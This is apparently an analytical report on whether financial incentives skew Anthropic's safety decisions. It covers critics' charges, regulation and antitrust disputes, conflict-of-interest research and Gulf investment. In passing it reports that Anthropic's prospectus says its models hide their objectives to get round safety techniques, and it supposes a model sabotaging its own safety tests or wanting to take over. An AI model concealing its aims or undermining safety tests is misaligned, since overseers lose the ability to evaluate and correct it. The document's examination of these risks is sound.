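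### What would make Anthropic stop

If money is only a means, Anthropic must be willing to give it up in some circumstances, and Amodei says it is. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He also promised at the listing to wait for confidence that the company's systems are safe. He doesn't specify in either case what evidence would settle the question. Both statements depend on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and the critics complain that money affects those beliefs.

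Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, says he would want no further part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. The harder case is a model that might be able to take over the world and might want to, when nobody can tell. His view would then depend on what a pause would achieve. He might favour one if an announcement by Anthropic would persuade other companies to stop or governments to regulate. If rivals would dismiss it and carry on, he thinks it would be wrong for the company to sacrifice its place at the frontier.

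That is hard to reconcile with the promise Amodei made at the listing, which contained no exception for careless rivals. Under Karnofsky's reasoning, Anthropic could lack confidence in a model and still be right to proceed. The third version of the RSP is also closer to Karnofsky's view, because it dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if the company could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility.

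Anthropic could instead commit in advance to a specific rule. It could promise, for instance, to suspend training for 90 days, whatever its competitors do, if outside evaluators find a model sabotaging its own safety tests. Karnofsky thinks companies are unwise to make such promises, because as they learn more about the risks they may find that what they promised is pointless. He is probably right that some rules would turn out badly. But once Anthropic has a finished model to sell, it would find it harder to talk itself out of slowing down if it had already written the rule. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

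## The charge that Anthropic's warnings serve its own business

Other critics think Anthropic talks far too much about danger and delay. Like the critics who want the company to slow down, they believe that financial interest shapes what its leaders say about risk. But they conclude that the leaders exaggerate the danger of AI, or ask for rules and slowdowns that benefit Anthropic.

David Sacks has more influence on policy than most of these critics. He was the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar" until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him on fears about AI: "I think this is becoming a panic". When Amodei proposed new legislation in November, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that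 an industry has gained control of the rules that should restrain it.

The critics claim that frightening warnings advertise Anthropic's products, that strict rules burden its smaller rivals, and that an agreed slowdown protects its position.

### Alarm as advertising

Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes an old accusation that Anthropic does "doom marketing", hyping its products as so capable that they're dangerous. A warning that a model could break into a bank's computers is also a claim that the model is very good at finding weaknesses in software. The bank's head of security may want the model for defence, and an investor may decide that its maker is ahead of the field.

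Events in June 2026 added to this suspicion. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. Days later, according to Bloomberg Law, it published a blog post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development if developers worldwide agreed to it and somebody could enforce the agreement. Under those conditions, Anthropic would not have to slow down unless its competitors accepted the same limits.

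The timing alone is weak evidence. Anthropic raised private money early in the year and again in late May, filed a draft S-1 in June, published the S-1 in October and sold shares in November. A warning in almost any month would have fallen close to a financial event.

Some of the company's warnings are also poor advertisements. In a passage of the S-1 picked out by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic admits that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". A firm choosing payroll software might be impressed to hear that Claude is powerful, but would hardly want to hear that it may be hiding its aims from its developers.

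Warnings about AI's power can attract government attention as well as customers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that investors should have seen this coming, because a government will take an interest in anything powerful enough to scare people. This does not refute the charge, since Anthropic may have meant the warnings as advertising without foreseeing the government's response. It would be stronger evidence against the charge if the company kept up the warnings once it knew they could lead to restrictions.

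### Rules that small rivals can't afford

Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a dean at the University of Baltimore, makes the argument about competition in *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*, published by RealClearMarkets. He says that audits, licences and other compliance costs tend to shut out small companies and favour those with plenty of capital. For a company as valuable as Anthropic, he writes, strict regulation "seems less a brake than a moat".

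Suppose a law requires audits that cost every developer $50 million a year. Anthropic, with revenue running at $68 billion a year, would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $200 million would spend a quarter. The same law would burden the start-up far more, so Anthropic's defenders cannot answer Sheehan merely by pointing out that the rules would bind Anthropic too.

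Their answer is better for some rules than for others. Amodei wants legislation for frontier developers, so a start-up that only builds applications on other companies' models would have little to fear from it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that his plan includes tests, audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The audits fit Sheehan's theory well, but the speed limit doesn't, because it would restrict whichever companies are closest to automating their own research, while a developer a year behind could carry on and catch up. If Mowshowitz is right that automated research is the core of Anthropic's business plan, Amodei is asking Congress to restrict what his investors are paying for.

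Amodei also says a federal law should mostly be a floor, leaving states free to pass stricter rules. A company that hoped to control its regulator would more naturally ask for one national law that overrides the states. But a large legal department can cope with many state laws more easily than a small one can.

President Trump and his adviser Sacks both distrust the companies' call for regulation, but for opposite reasons. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Trump wondered why industry leaders would call for regulation that, if strongly implemented, "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thinks the rules would help the companies. Either could be right, depending on the details of the law.

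People can also fear regulatory capture without thinking that the dangers of AI are exaggerated. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf holds much the same view. Both want stricter rules written by somebody else.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its products cause. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks objects to any approval process that would replace liability. Liability would give Anthropic a reason to prevent ordinary harms, such as a faulty model that wipes a customer's records. It works much less well for the disasters Amodei describes, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Anthropic tells investors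 in the S-1 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### The antitrust suit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Sacks replied that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He also told the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

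Antitrust law tends to forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim, according to Huamani, that the chief executives' exchange amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They trace the coordination to a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

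The plaintiffs don't object if each company slows down by itself, or if the companies ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said there was no need to wait for one, which may help the plaintiffs. They still have to show that the companies made an agreement, since four executives can publicly praise the same idea without making one.

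The suit gives little support to the view that the danger is invented. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. He objects to letting these companies decide.

An agreed slowdown could save Anthropic money. If every leading developer trained less, Anthropic could use more of its chips to serve paying customers and would have less reason to fear losing them. But a slower industry would also delay the growth that investors are paying for.

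A slowdown could protect Anthropic's lead only if it had one, and observers disagreed about that. In June Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put it in "pole position", ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, but warned that the lead could be fleeting. Karpf thought in mid-September that it was still winning. Mowshowitz thinks it struggled against OpenAI that quarter and that its models compared less well with rivals' for a time. Critics could find a selfish motive for Amodei's proposal in either case, because a slowdown would help Anthropic keep a lead if it was ahead or catch up if it was falling behind.

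### What Anthropic tells investors

Executives choose their words carefully in an S-1, because investors who lose money can sue over misleading statements or missing warnings. In its S-1, Anthropic presents safety partly as an attraction, telling prospective shareholders on the cover that its legal structure is consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. This makes commercial sense for a company that sells mainly to businesses, since a bank, for example, will prefer a supplier whose model keeps data private and follows instructions. Anthropic evidently thinks a trustworthy reputation is worth money, because it also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

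A supplier can have a reputation for careful engineering without having one for predicting catastrophe, though. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its public positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company lists investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and difficulties over visas for its staff. It also mentions an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and the possibility that export controls will return. It still says it expects to continue its political advocacy.

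Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic, against 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. The quantity of warnings shows little about motive, because lawyers have good reason to list everything that could go wrong, whether or not the managers worry about it.

Nolan considers the disclosures in Anthropic's share prospectus perhaps the wildest that any company has made before going public, but Mowshowitz, who compares them with what Anthropic says elsewhere, thinks they play the danger down "quite a lot". He finds only brief mentions of existential risk, and thinks the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. If fear sold shares, Anthropic would probably not tone down the danger in its prospectus. Mowshowitz's reading supports the critics who say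 that money makes Anthropic too relaxed about risk. It does not rule out scarier messages for other audiences, such as legislators or prospective recruits.

### Worries that came before the product

Anthropic's founders were concerned about safety before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before they helped found the company, so they can't have written it to promote Claude. The paper dealt with machines that do damage because their designers gave them badly chosen goals, such as a cleaning robot that is rewarded only for speed and knocks over a vase. But it deliberately set extreme scenarios aside, so it is better evidence that they had long been interested in safety than that they had long feared human extinction. People can also hold a belief sincerely for years and still learn to use it in a sales pitch.

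Defenders also point to the harm Anthropic has suffered for its positions. In August a federal court found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech in the Pentagon dispute, although an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label in September. That dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it shows that Anthropic will lose business over some principles, but not that its predictions about AI are honest. The promise in the S-1 to continue its advocacy is more relevant, because by October the company knew how the government might respond. If its advocacy had been only a misjudged advertising campaign, Anthropic would probably have changed the message.

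On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This is awkward for both sets of critics. The delay was the kind of single-company slowdown that Sacks and the plaintiffs say they would accept, and the announcement came less than two weeks after the listing, too late to help sell the offering. But the shares reached a record high three days later, so any cost to shareholders was hard to see.

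### One motive, two opposite charges

When Anthropic issues a warning, some critics can say it is using fear to sell its products, and when it releases a model, others can say it puts sales first. A financial motive would explain either choice equally well, so the choice cannot confirm that motive. Criticism from both sides also does not show that Anthropic has found a sensible middle, because both charges could be true.

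The charges can be combined into a theory that makes predictions. An airline might warn the public that careless carriers are deadly and still let its own planes take off with a warning light on. Similarly, a company that follows its financial interest would emphasize the dangers of AI in general and of rivals' models, where raising alarm does it little harm, and play down the dangers of a model it is about to sell. It would support rules that hurt competitors more than itself and resist other rules. It would slow down when others did, but rarely on its own.

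Internal documents would be the best test. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. If private messages showed that he and his colleagues believed the chance was 1%, the charge of fear marketing would be hard to answer. Messages showing that testers had found a new model more alarming than the company admitted on releasing it would give the critics who want a slowdown their evidence. The antitrust suit could reveal some of these messages, because plaintiffs whose case survives the early stages can usually demand relevant documents.

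Outsiders can make some checks without them. Independent testers can measure whether a model that Anthropic called dangerous could do what the company said. If Anthropic repeatedly overstated its models' hacking abilities, for example, that would suggest advertising. Repeatedly overstating its safeguards would suggest a bias towards release. Its lobbying over the details of a bill would be informative too, especially if it had to choose between an audit that every developer must pay for and a limit on the pace of development that binds only the leading companies.

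## What research on conflicts of interest shows

The critics' case depends on the premise that large gains bias honest people. Nobody has tested this on AI executives, but psychologists, lawyers and medical researchers have studied it for decades in other settings. They have mostly found that people favour whichever side they are on and underestimate how biased they are, though it is harder to show that money causes the bias.

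### How honest people reach convenient conclusions

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people believe what they want to only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They are biased in how they search for evidence. Someone who hopes to do well at university, for example, remembers past successes more readily than failures, and doesn't notice that they could also have found memories to support the opposite conclusion.

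In one of Kunda's experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, so heavy consumers probably weren't just better informed about caffeine. Among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious.

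In a later study, Sherman and Kunda told some people that caffeine made a disease worse and others that it slowed the disease down. People whose caffeine habits put them in danger, given what they had been told, rated the research methods as less sound, but they could still tell the strong parts of the method from the weak ones. Kunda concluded that the need for a plausible conclusion limits the bias, which suggests that people find it easiest to deceive themselves when the evidence is ambiguous.

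In *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, Moore and Loewenstein (2004) cite the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's description of how people ask "Can I believe it?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe it?" about an unwelcome one. A manager applies these two standards by repeating a safety test when the result is alarming but accepting the result when it is reassuring.

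Moore and Loewenstein also argue that self-interest works quickly and without effort, whereas professional duty takes deliberate thought. If so, busy people are more susceptible to self-interest. Moore and Loewenstein cite an experiment in which people memorising a seven-digit number chose cake over fruit salad more often than people memorising two digits. Choosing a snack is very different from making decisions about AI safety, and much of this literature consists of small laboratory studies from before psychologists routinely repeated each other's experiments.

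### Two sides and one case file

A better test gives two people the same evidence and assigns them to opposite sides at random. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) did this with 98 business students. In each pair, one student played a plaintiff claiming $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car, and the other played the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, then guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded. They earned money or course credit for guessing close to the actual award, which was $30,560.

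Plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average. The pairs then had half an hour to settle, and each side lost $5,000 of its imaginary money in legal fees for every five minutes the talks lasted. Even so, 35% of the pairs failed to agree.

That was the result for about half the pairs. The researchers asked the others to write down the weaknesses of their own case before guessing. The gap between their guesses was smaller, at $4,676, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size, and only 4% failed to settle. In the team's earlier work, just telling people about the bias had no effect. The people who were told expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

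Autor's lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe an earlier version of the experiment in which some people learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. The idea was that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated that version in a computer laboratory. As in the original, people who knew their role before reading settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian comparison of the hypotheses favoured the one with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, because the effect was in the same direction and people who weighed the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for the drop in settlements,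 though a sceptic could reasonably call it a failure. Either way, the original study probably overstated how much the bias harms negotiations.

The bias in people's predictions looks more robust. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) used data from 391 law students who argued a real insider-trading case in class. Over half of those who had to argue for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under a fifth of those who had to argue for the defendant. Most students had been on their side for 40 minutes or less. In two of the six terms, Spamann reminded half the students to answer as a "neutral, sober observer", but this had no detectable effect.

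These students gained nothing if their side won. Engel and Glöckner found in *Role Induced Bias in Court* that people who had played a prosecutor or defence lawyer remained biased after they stopped, even though they expected a substantial reward for accuracy. Spamann therefore avoids the term "motivated reasoning". Bias that outlasts any reason for wanting a particular answer may come from having already put together a coherent story. An Anthropic manager who has spent years explaining why the company should build frontier AI could have this bias, and selling all their shares wouldn't remove it.

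### Is it the money?

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) first studied 139 professional auditors from one of the four biggest accounting firms. The auditors read five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company in question had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

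An eight-point gap is modest, but the auditors had very little reason to be biased. The client was imaginary, and nobody would ask them to defend their answers. If anything, they were on guard against bias, since they had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and had signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. The study is also a reason for critics to be restrained, because auditors hired by the company still rejected its accounts 71% of the time.

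The researchers then varied the pay. They put 112 people in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an adviser for each side. The advisers also gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. On average, sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

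Some advisers received a flat fee. Others earned more if their client got a better price, or could hope that the client would reward them with further business. These differences in pay had no significant effect on the private valuations. The advisers came to believe their own side's case even when they gained nothing from it, and the researchers couldn't show that financial incentives strengthened this bias.

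This is only weak evidence against the claim that money in particular distorts Anthropic's judgement. The experiment had 56 advisers spread over six groups, so it could have detected only a large effect of pay. The sums were also just a few dollars, so it doesn't show what effect a fortune in shares would have.

Moore and colleagues suggest one reason pay might matter less than loyalty. People who know they argued for the money can admit it to themselves, so they don't need to believe what they said. That admission is harder for somebody who joined a company to protect humanity and also became rich there.

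The advisers knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. Karnofsky and Carlsmith deserve credit for openly discussing their own possible bias at Anthropic, but these results suggest that people who discuss their bias may still correct for far too little of it.

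A whole firm can drift in the same way. Moore and Loewenstein recount that Arthur Andersen, who founded the accounting firm of that name, once refused to approve a client's inflated profits, saying he wouldn't do it for all the money in Chicago. By the time of the Enron scandal, the firm's salesmen had gained influence at the expense of its ethics staff, and it was telling recruits that it was a business partner to its clients. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far it has gone. The history fits the idea of incentive capture well, but Andersen is a single example, chosen because it collapsed, and plenty of firms with similar conflicts did not collapse.

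### What happens in drug trials

Medicine offers evidence from real decisions with billions of dollars at stake. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, examined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded trials of drugs and medical devices with trials funded by others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

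Manufacturers' trials were 27% more likely than independent trials to find that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 company trials would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions. They had too little data to say whether sponsorship affected the side effects that trials reported.

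The usual checks on trial quality didn't explain the difference. Manufacturers' trials did about as well on most of them, and better on "blinding", which means hiding from patients or researchers who is getting which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. A manufacturer can also run a flawless trial that compares its drug with a weak competitor, or measure only the outcomes on which its drug is likely to do well.

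Some of the difference may have an innocent explanation. Nobody assigns sponsors to drugs at random, and a company that knows its products may pay mainly for trials it has good reason to expect to succeed. The pattern also doesn't appear everywhere. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of the question in surgery, of which five found a link and six did not.

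How much of a trial's funding comes from industry seems to matter, as well as whether any does. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports favourable results in 92% of widely cited trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. This is also a correlation, and the more promising drugs may have needed less money from outside industry.

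The medical evidence suggests that financial interests bias conclusions enough to be a concern, though they are far from determining every conclusion. Drug companies also have to satisfy regulators who examine their data before a product goes on sale. A developer judging its own AI model usually faces less outside scrutiny of this kind.

### Why admitting the conflict may not help

A common remedy is to disclose the conflict and let the audience allow for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this by asking people to estimate the value of a jar of coins. The estimators earned more for accuracy, but the advisers who helped them earned more if the estimate was too high. When the advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

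The researchers proposed two reasons, which they tested further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers who expect their audience to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel less obliged to hold back because they have warned the audience.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss several other studies in which disclosure instead made advice more honest, often because the audience could later see how accurate the advice was or punish bad advisers. They object that lying was unrealistically easy to spot in these studies. Many advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value and recommended a figure outside it. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes too many painkillers may sincerely think the patient needs them, and nobody can easily prove otherwise.

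Cain is defending his own earlier work here, but the two sets of results are compatible. Disclosure can discourage lies that the audience will later discover, while doing little about sincere bias when the right answer is unclear. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research finding that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions for several kinds of branded and generic drugs. A federal law had little effect on the average payment from drug companies to doctors and led the companies to pay larger amounts to fewer doctors.

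Anthropic's financial interest is public, and Karnofsky tells listeners to bear it in mind, which is better than hiding it. But listeners still have to work out how much to discount what they hear, and the coin-jar experiments suggest they will discount it too little.

### From the laboratory to a delayed model

A company deciding whether to delay an AI model differs from a student arguing about a motorcycle in some ways that make bias more likely. One is that the company rarely gets feedback on its decisions. Babcock and colleagues doubted that even experienced litigants would learn from their mistakes, because people who keep losing in court can blame the judge. An AI company gets less feedback than litigants do. If it releases a dangerous model and nothing happens for a year, its managers may conclude that the model was safe, even though they were only lucky. If they hold a model back,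 they may never find out whether they needed to.

More information won't necessarily make judgements less biased. Thompson and Loewenstein found in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992) that negotiators with more background information made more self-serving judgements about what was fair. A 300-page safety report contains more material than a 10-page one to support either a reassuring or an alarming interpretation.

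Anthropic's financial stakes are also far larger than those in any experiment. People with billions of dollars at risk have a much stronger reason to want a particular answer, but they have the time and expert help to reach the right one. None of the experiments shows which effect is stronger. The drug trials come closest, and the bias in them was real but limited.

Anthropic's leaders would also suffer in a catastrophe, which should make them more careful. Kunda describes experiments in which students read arguments for policies such as higher tuition fees. Students who expected the policy to affect them examined the arguments more closely and were more easily persuaded by strong ones, even though they disliked the conclusion.

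But being in danger can also give people a reason not to believe in the danger, as it seems to have done for the women who consumed a lot of caffeine. The comparison is imperfect, because a woman who had drunk coffee for years couldn't undo that, whereas a company can still delay a model. Kunda points out that people can think hard and still be biased. Moore and colleagues add that immediate and certain incentives influence people more than remote and uncertain ones. A fall in the share price on the day of a delay is immediate, while a catastrophe is uncertain, and managers can tell themselves that it would probably come from somebody else's model.

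People's judgement also depends on whom they must answer to. Kunda reports that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgements to others, but only if they know this before they see the evidence. However, Moore and colleagues note that when people know what their audience wants to hear, their judgements tend to shift towards it. By this reasoning, managers who know they will have to defend a release to independent examiners should judge it better than managers who expect to explain a delay to shareholders.

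The research therefore makes it likely that Anthropic's judgement leans towards continuing, but it doesn't measure how far. It also suggests that people with no shares would lean the same way if they worked there long enough, so money could explain a small or large part of the leaning.

### How much a go-ahead is worth

An outsider who can't measure the bias can still allow for it. The example here starts from a lower chance of danger than the earlier one of a disinterested panel and a biased management, which started from even odds. The numbers in both are illustrative.

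Suppose 200 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, so each model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before anyone judges it. A neutral judge says "slow down" for 80% of the dangerous models and, mistakenly, for 10% of the safe ones. A judge with a financial interest in continuing says it for only 40% of the dangerous models and 2% of the safe ones.

| | Neutral judge | Interested judge |
|---|---|---|
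| "Go ahead", model dangerous | 40 | 120 |
| "Go ahead", model safe | 720 | 784 |
| Chance of danger after "go ahead" | 40 ÷ 760 = about 5% | 120 ÷ 904 = about 13% |
| "Slow down", model dangerous | 160 | 80 |
| "Slow down", model safe | 80 | 16 |
| Chance of danger after "slow down" | 160 ÷ 240 = about 67% | 80 ÷ 96 = about 83% |

Reassurance from the interested judge still lowers the estimated chance of danger, but by less than half as much as reassurance from the neutral judge. A warning from the interested judge is stronger evidence, because that judge rarely gives one without a good reason.

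The judge with a financial interest lets through 120 dangerous models instead of 40, but delays only 16 safe ones instead of 80. A customer might prefer that judge if the worst outcome were a buggy spreadsheet, but few people would if it were a catastrophe.

Agreement among like-minded colleagues can add little. With the same numbers, approval from a second interested judge would lower the danger to about 9% if that judge reached the verdict independently, but the danger would stay close to 13% if the judge merely read the same report with the same hopes.

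American courts normally exclude hearsay, a report of what somebody said outside court, but they admit some statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. Lawyers call these "statements against interest".

A warning from the interested judge carries extra weight only if the financial interest suppresses a larger share of false alarms than of true warnings. In the example, it removes four-fifths of the false alarms but only half of the true warnings. If it had halved both, the judge would say "slow down" for 40% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, and a warning would imply a 67% chance of danger, the same as the neutral judge's. Kunda's work offers some support for this assumption, since people find it easier to explain away weak evidence, and false alarms probably rest on weak evidence more often than true warnings do. Nobody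 has measured whether bias works this way at an AI company.

A warning must also harm the speaker's interests to count as a statement against interest. If fear attracts customers, a speech about the dangers of AI doesn't qualify. Neither does announcing a delay when the model wasn't going to be ready anyway. Holding back a finished model that customers want to buy comes much closer.

### Arguments that anyone can check

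A conflict of interest is a reason to discount only the claims that a listener has to take on trust. If an estate agent says that a house is a bargain, the agent's commission is a good reason to doubt it. But if the agent adds that the identical house next door sold for $50,000 more last month, the buyer can look up the sale, and the commission doesn't affect whether it happened.

Many arguments combine claims that outsiders can check with claims that depend on the speaker's judgement. Anthropic might defend a release by saying that a rival already sells a model with the same hacking ability, that its own safety filters block nearly all attempts at misuse, and that the model isn't hiding its aims. Anyone can test the rival's model, and outside experts can test the filters if Anthropic gives them access. The claim about hidden aims depends heavily on how Anthropic's staff interpret their own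 experiments, so Anthropic's financial interest is a reason to discount it much more than the other two. That interest doesn't show that any of the three claims is false.

An interested party chooses which claims to present, so checking each one isn't always enough. The estate agent may have told the truth about the house next door and said nothing about the damp in the cellar. The company drug trials in the Cochrane review passed the standard quality checks and still favoured their sponsors more often. An outsider examining Anthropic's case for a release should also ask which tests the company decided not to run, and whether it chose the passing score before or after seeing the results.

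## Investment from the Gulf states

In July 2025, the magazine WIRED obtained a message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. Neither country is a democracy, and less than a year earlier he had written that democracies should decide how powerful AI enters the world. The message let outsiders see Anthropic's leaders weigh money against a principle, which is rare. Amodei gave his reasons and the objections to them, and some of what he said can now be checked against later events.

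### Saudi money and the FTX shares

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid $500 million for Anthropic shares before it collapsed in 2022. By March 2024 those shares were about 8% of the company, and FTX's administrators were selling them to repay its customers. CNBC reported, according to The Block, that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers and that its executives cited national security.

CNBC also reported that Anthropic was willing to accept other sovereign wealth funds, including Mubadala, which is owned by Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital emirate. That month a Mubadala subsidiary agreed to buy about $500 million of FTX's Anthropic shares, more than any other buyer. FTX eventually got about $1.3 billion for its whole stake, so Mubadala's part came to roughly 3% of Anthropic. All the money went to FTX's estate.

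An Abu Dhabi state fund became a shareholder 16 months before Amodei's message, in a sale that brought Anthropic no cash. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the critics' account, that the company kept Gulf money out until it needed some. But tolerating a shareholder who bought shares from someone else is different from asking a government for money.

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good that AI could do. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his view that democracies should "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world", partly because authoritarian states might otherwise overpower them. He gives a similar reason for building frontier models.

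### The message to staff

By the summer of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was already working closely with Gulf states. In January it had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project backed by MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, and in May it announced plans for a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue for the first half of that year was $1.2 billion.

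Amodei told his staff that investors in the Middle East had $100 billion or more available, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without access to that money. He wanted purely financial investment, in which a fund could profit from its shares but would get no say in how the company develops or uses its models.

He distinguished this from building big data centres in the region, which Anthropic had lobbied against. A data centre contains scarce chips and a copy of any model running there, and a government that controls the site could seize either one. As a shareholder in the developer, a government can collect the gains, complain to the managers or sell its shares.

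Amodei admitted that the plan would "enrich dictators". He called this "a real downside" but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He also warned of a subtler risk, that managers hoping for several billion dollars from a fund in the next round would be careful not to annoy it, even if it had no vote and asked for nothing. He proposed to find out how much the funds would invest without conditions, and to hold firm if they asked for any.

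Amodei blamed the position on competition. Anthropic had wanted the US government to stop every developer from building large data centres in the Gulf, because otherwise each would gain an advantage by getting closer to the region's rulers than the last. The government did not stop them. Amodei argued that a company can support a ban that binds everyone and, if the ban isn't adopted, reluctantly do what its rivals are doing without contradicting itself. His proposal was milder than what he had wanted banned, since rivals were building data centres in the Gulf and he was seeking only investment.

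Much of the press was scathing about the plan. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called it an "ethical reversal", though he thought the dilemma might be unavoidable for AI companies. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* accused Amodei of "seeing the dollar signs" and of abandoning the position Anthropic took when it refused Saudi money. That comparison is weak, because the plan concerned Qatar and the UAE, and Anthropic had already accepted an Emirati buyer for the FTX shares. The Decoder made a better comparison, between the message and Amodei's essay on democracies.

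### Which funds invested

The first investment came from Qatar. About six weeks after the leak, Anthropic listed the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), the country's sovereign wealth fund, among the "significant investors" in a $13 billion round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as capital the company had "previously ignored". According to bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025), the size of the QIA's stake had not been disclosed. Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news service, reports that the fund invested again in both of Anthropic's large rounds in 2026.

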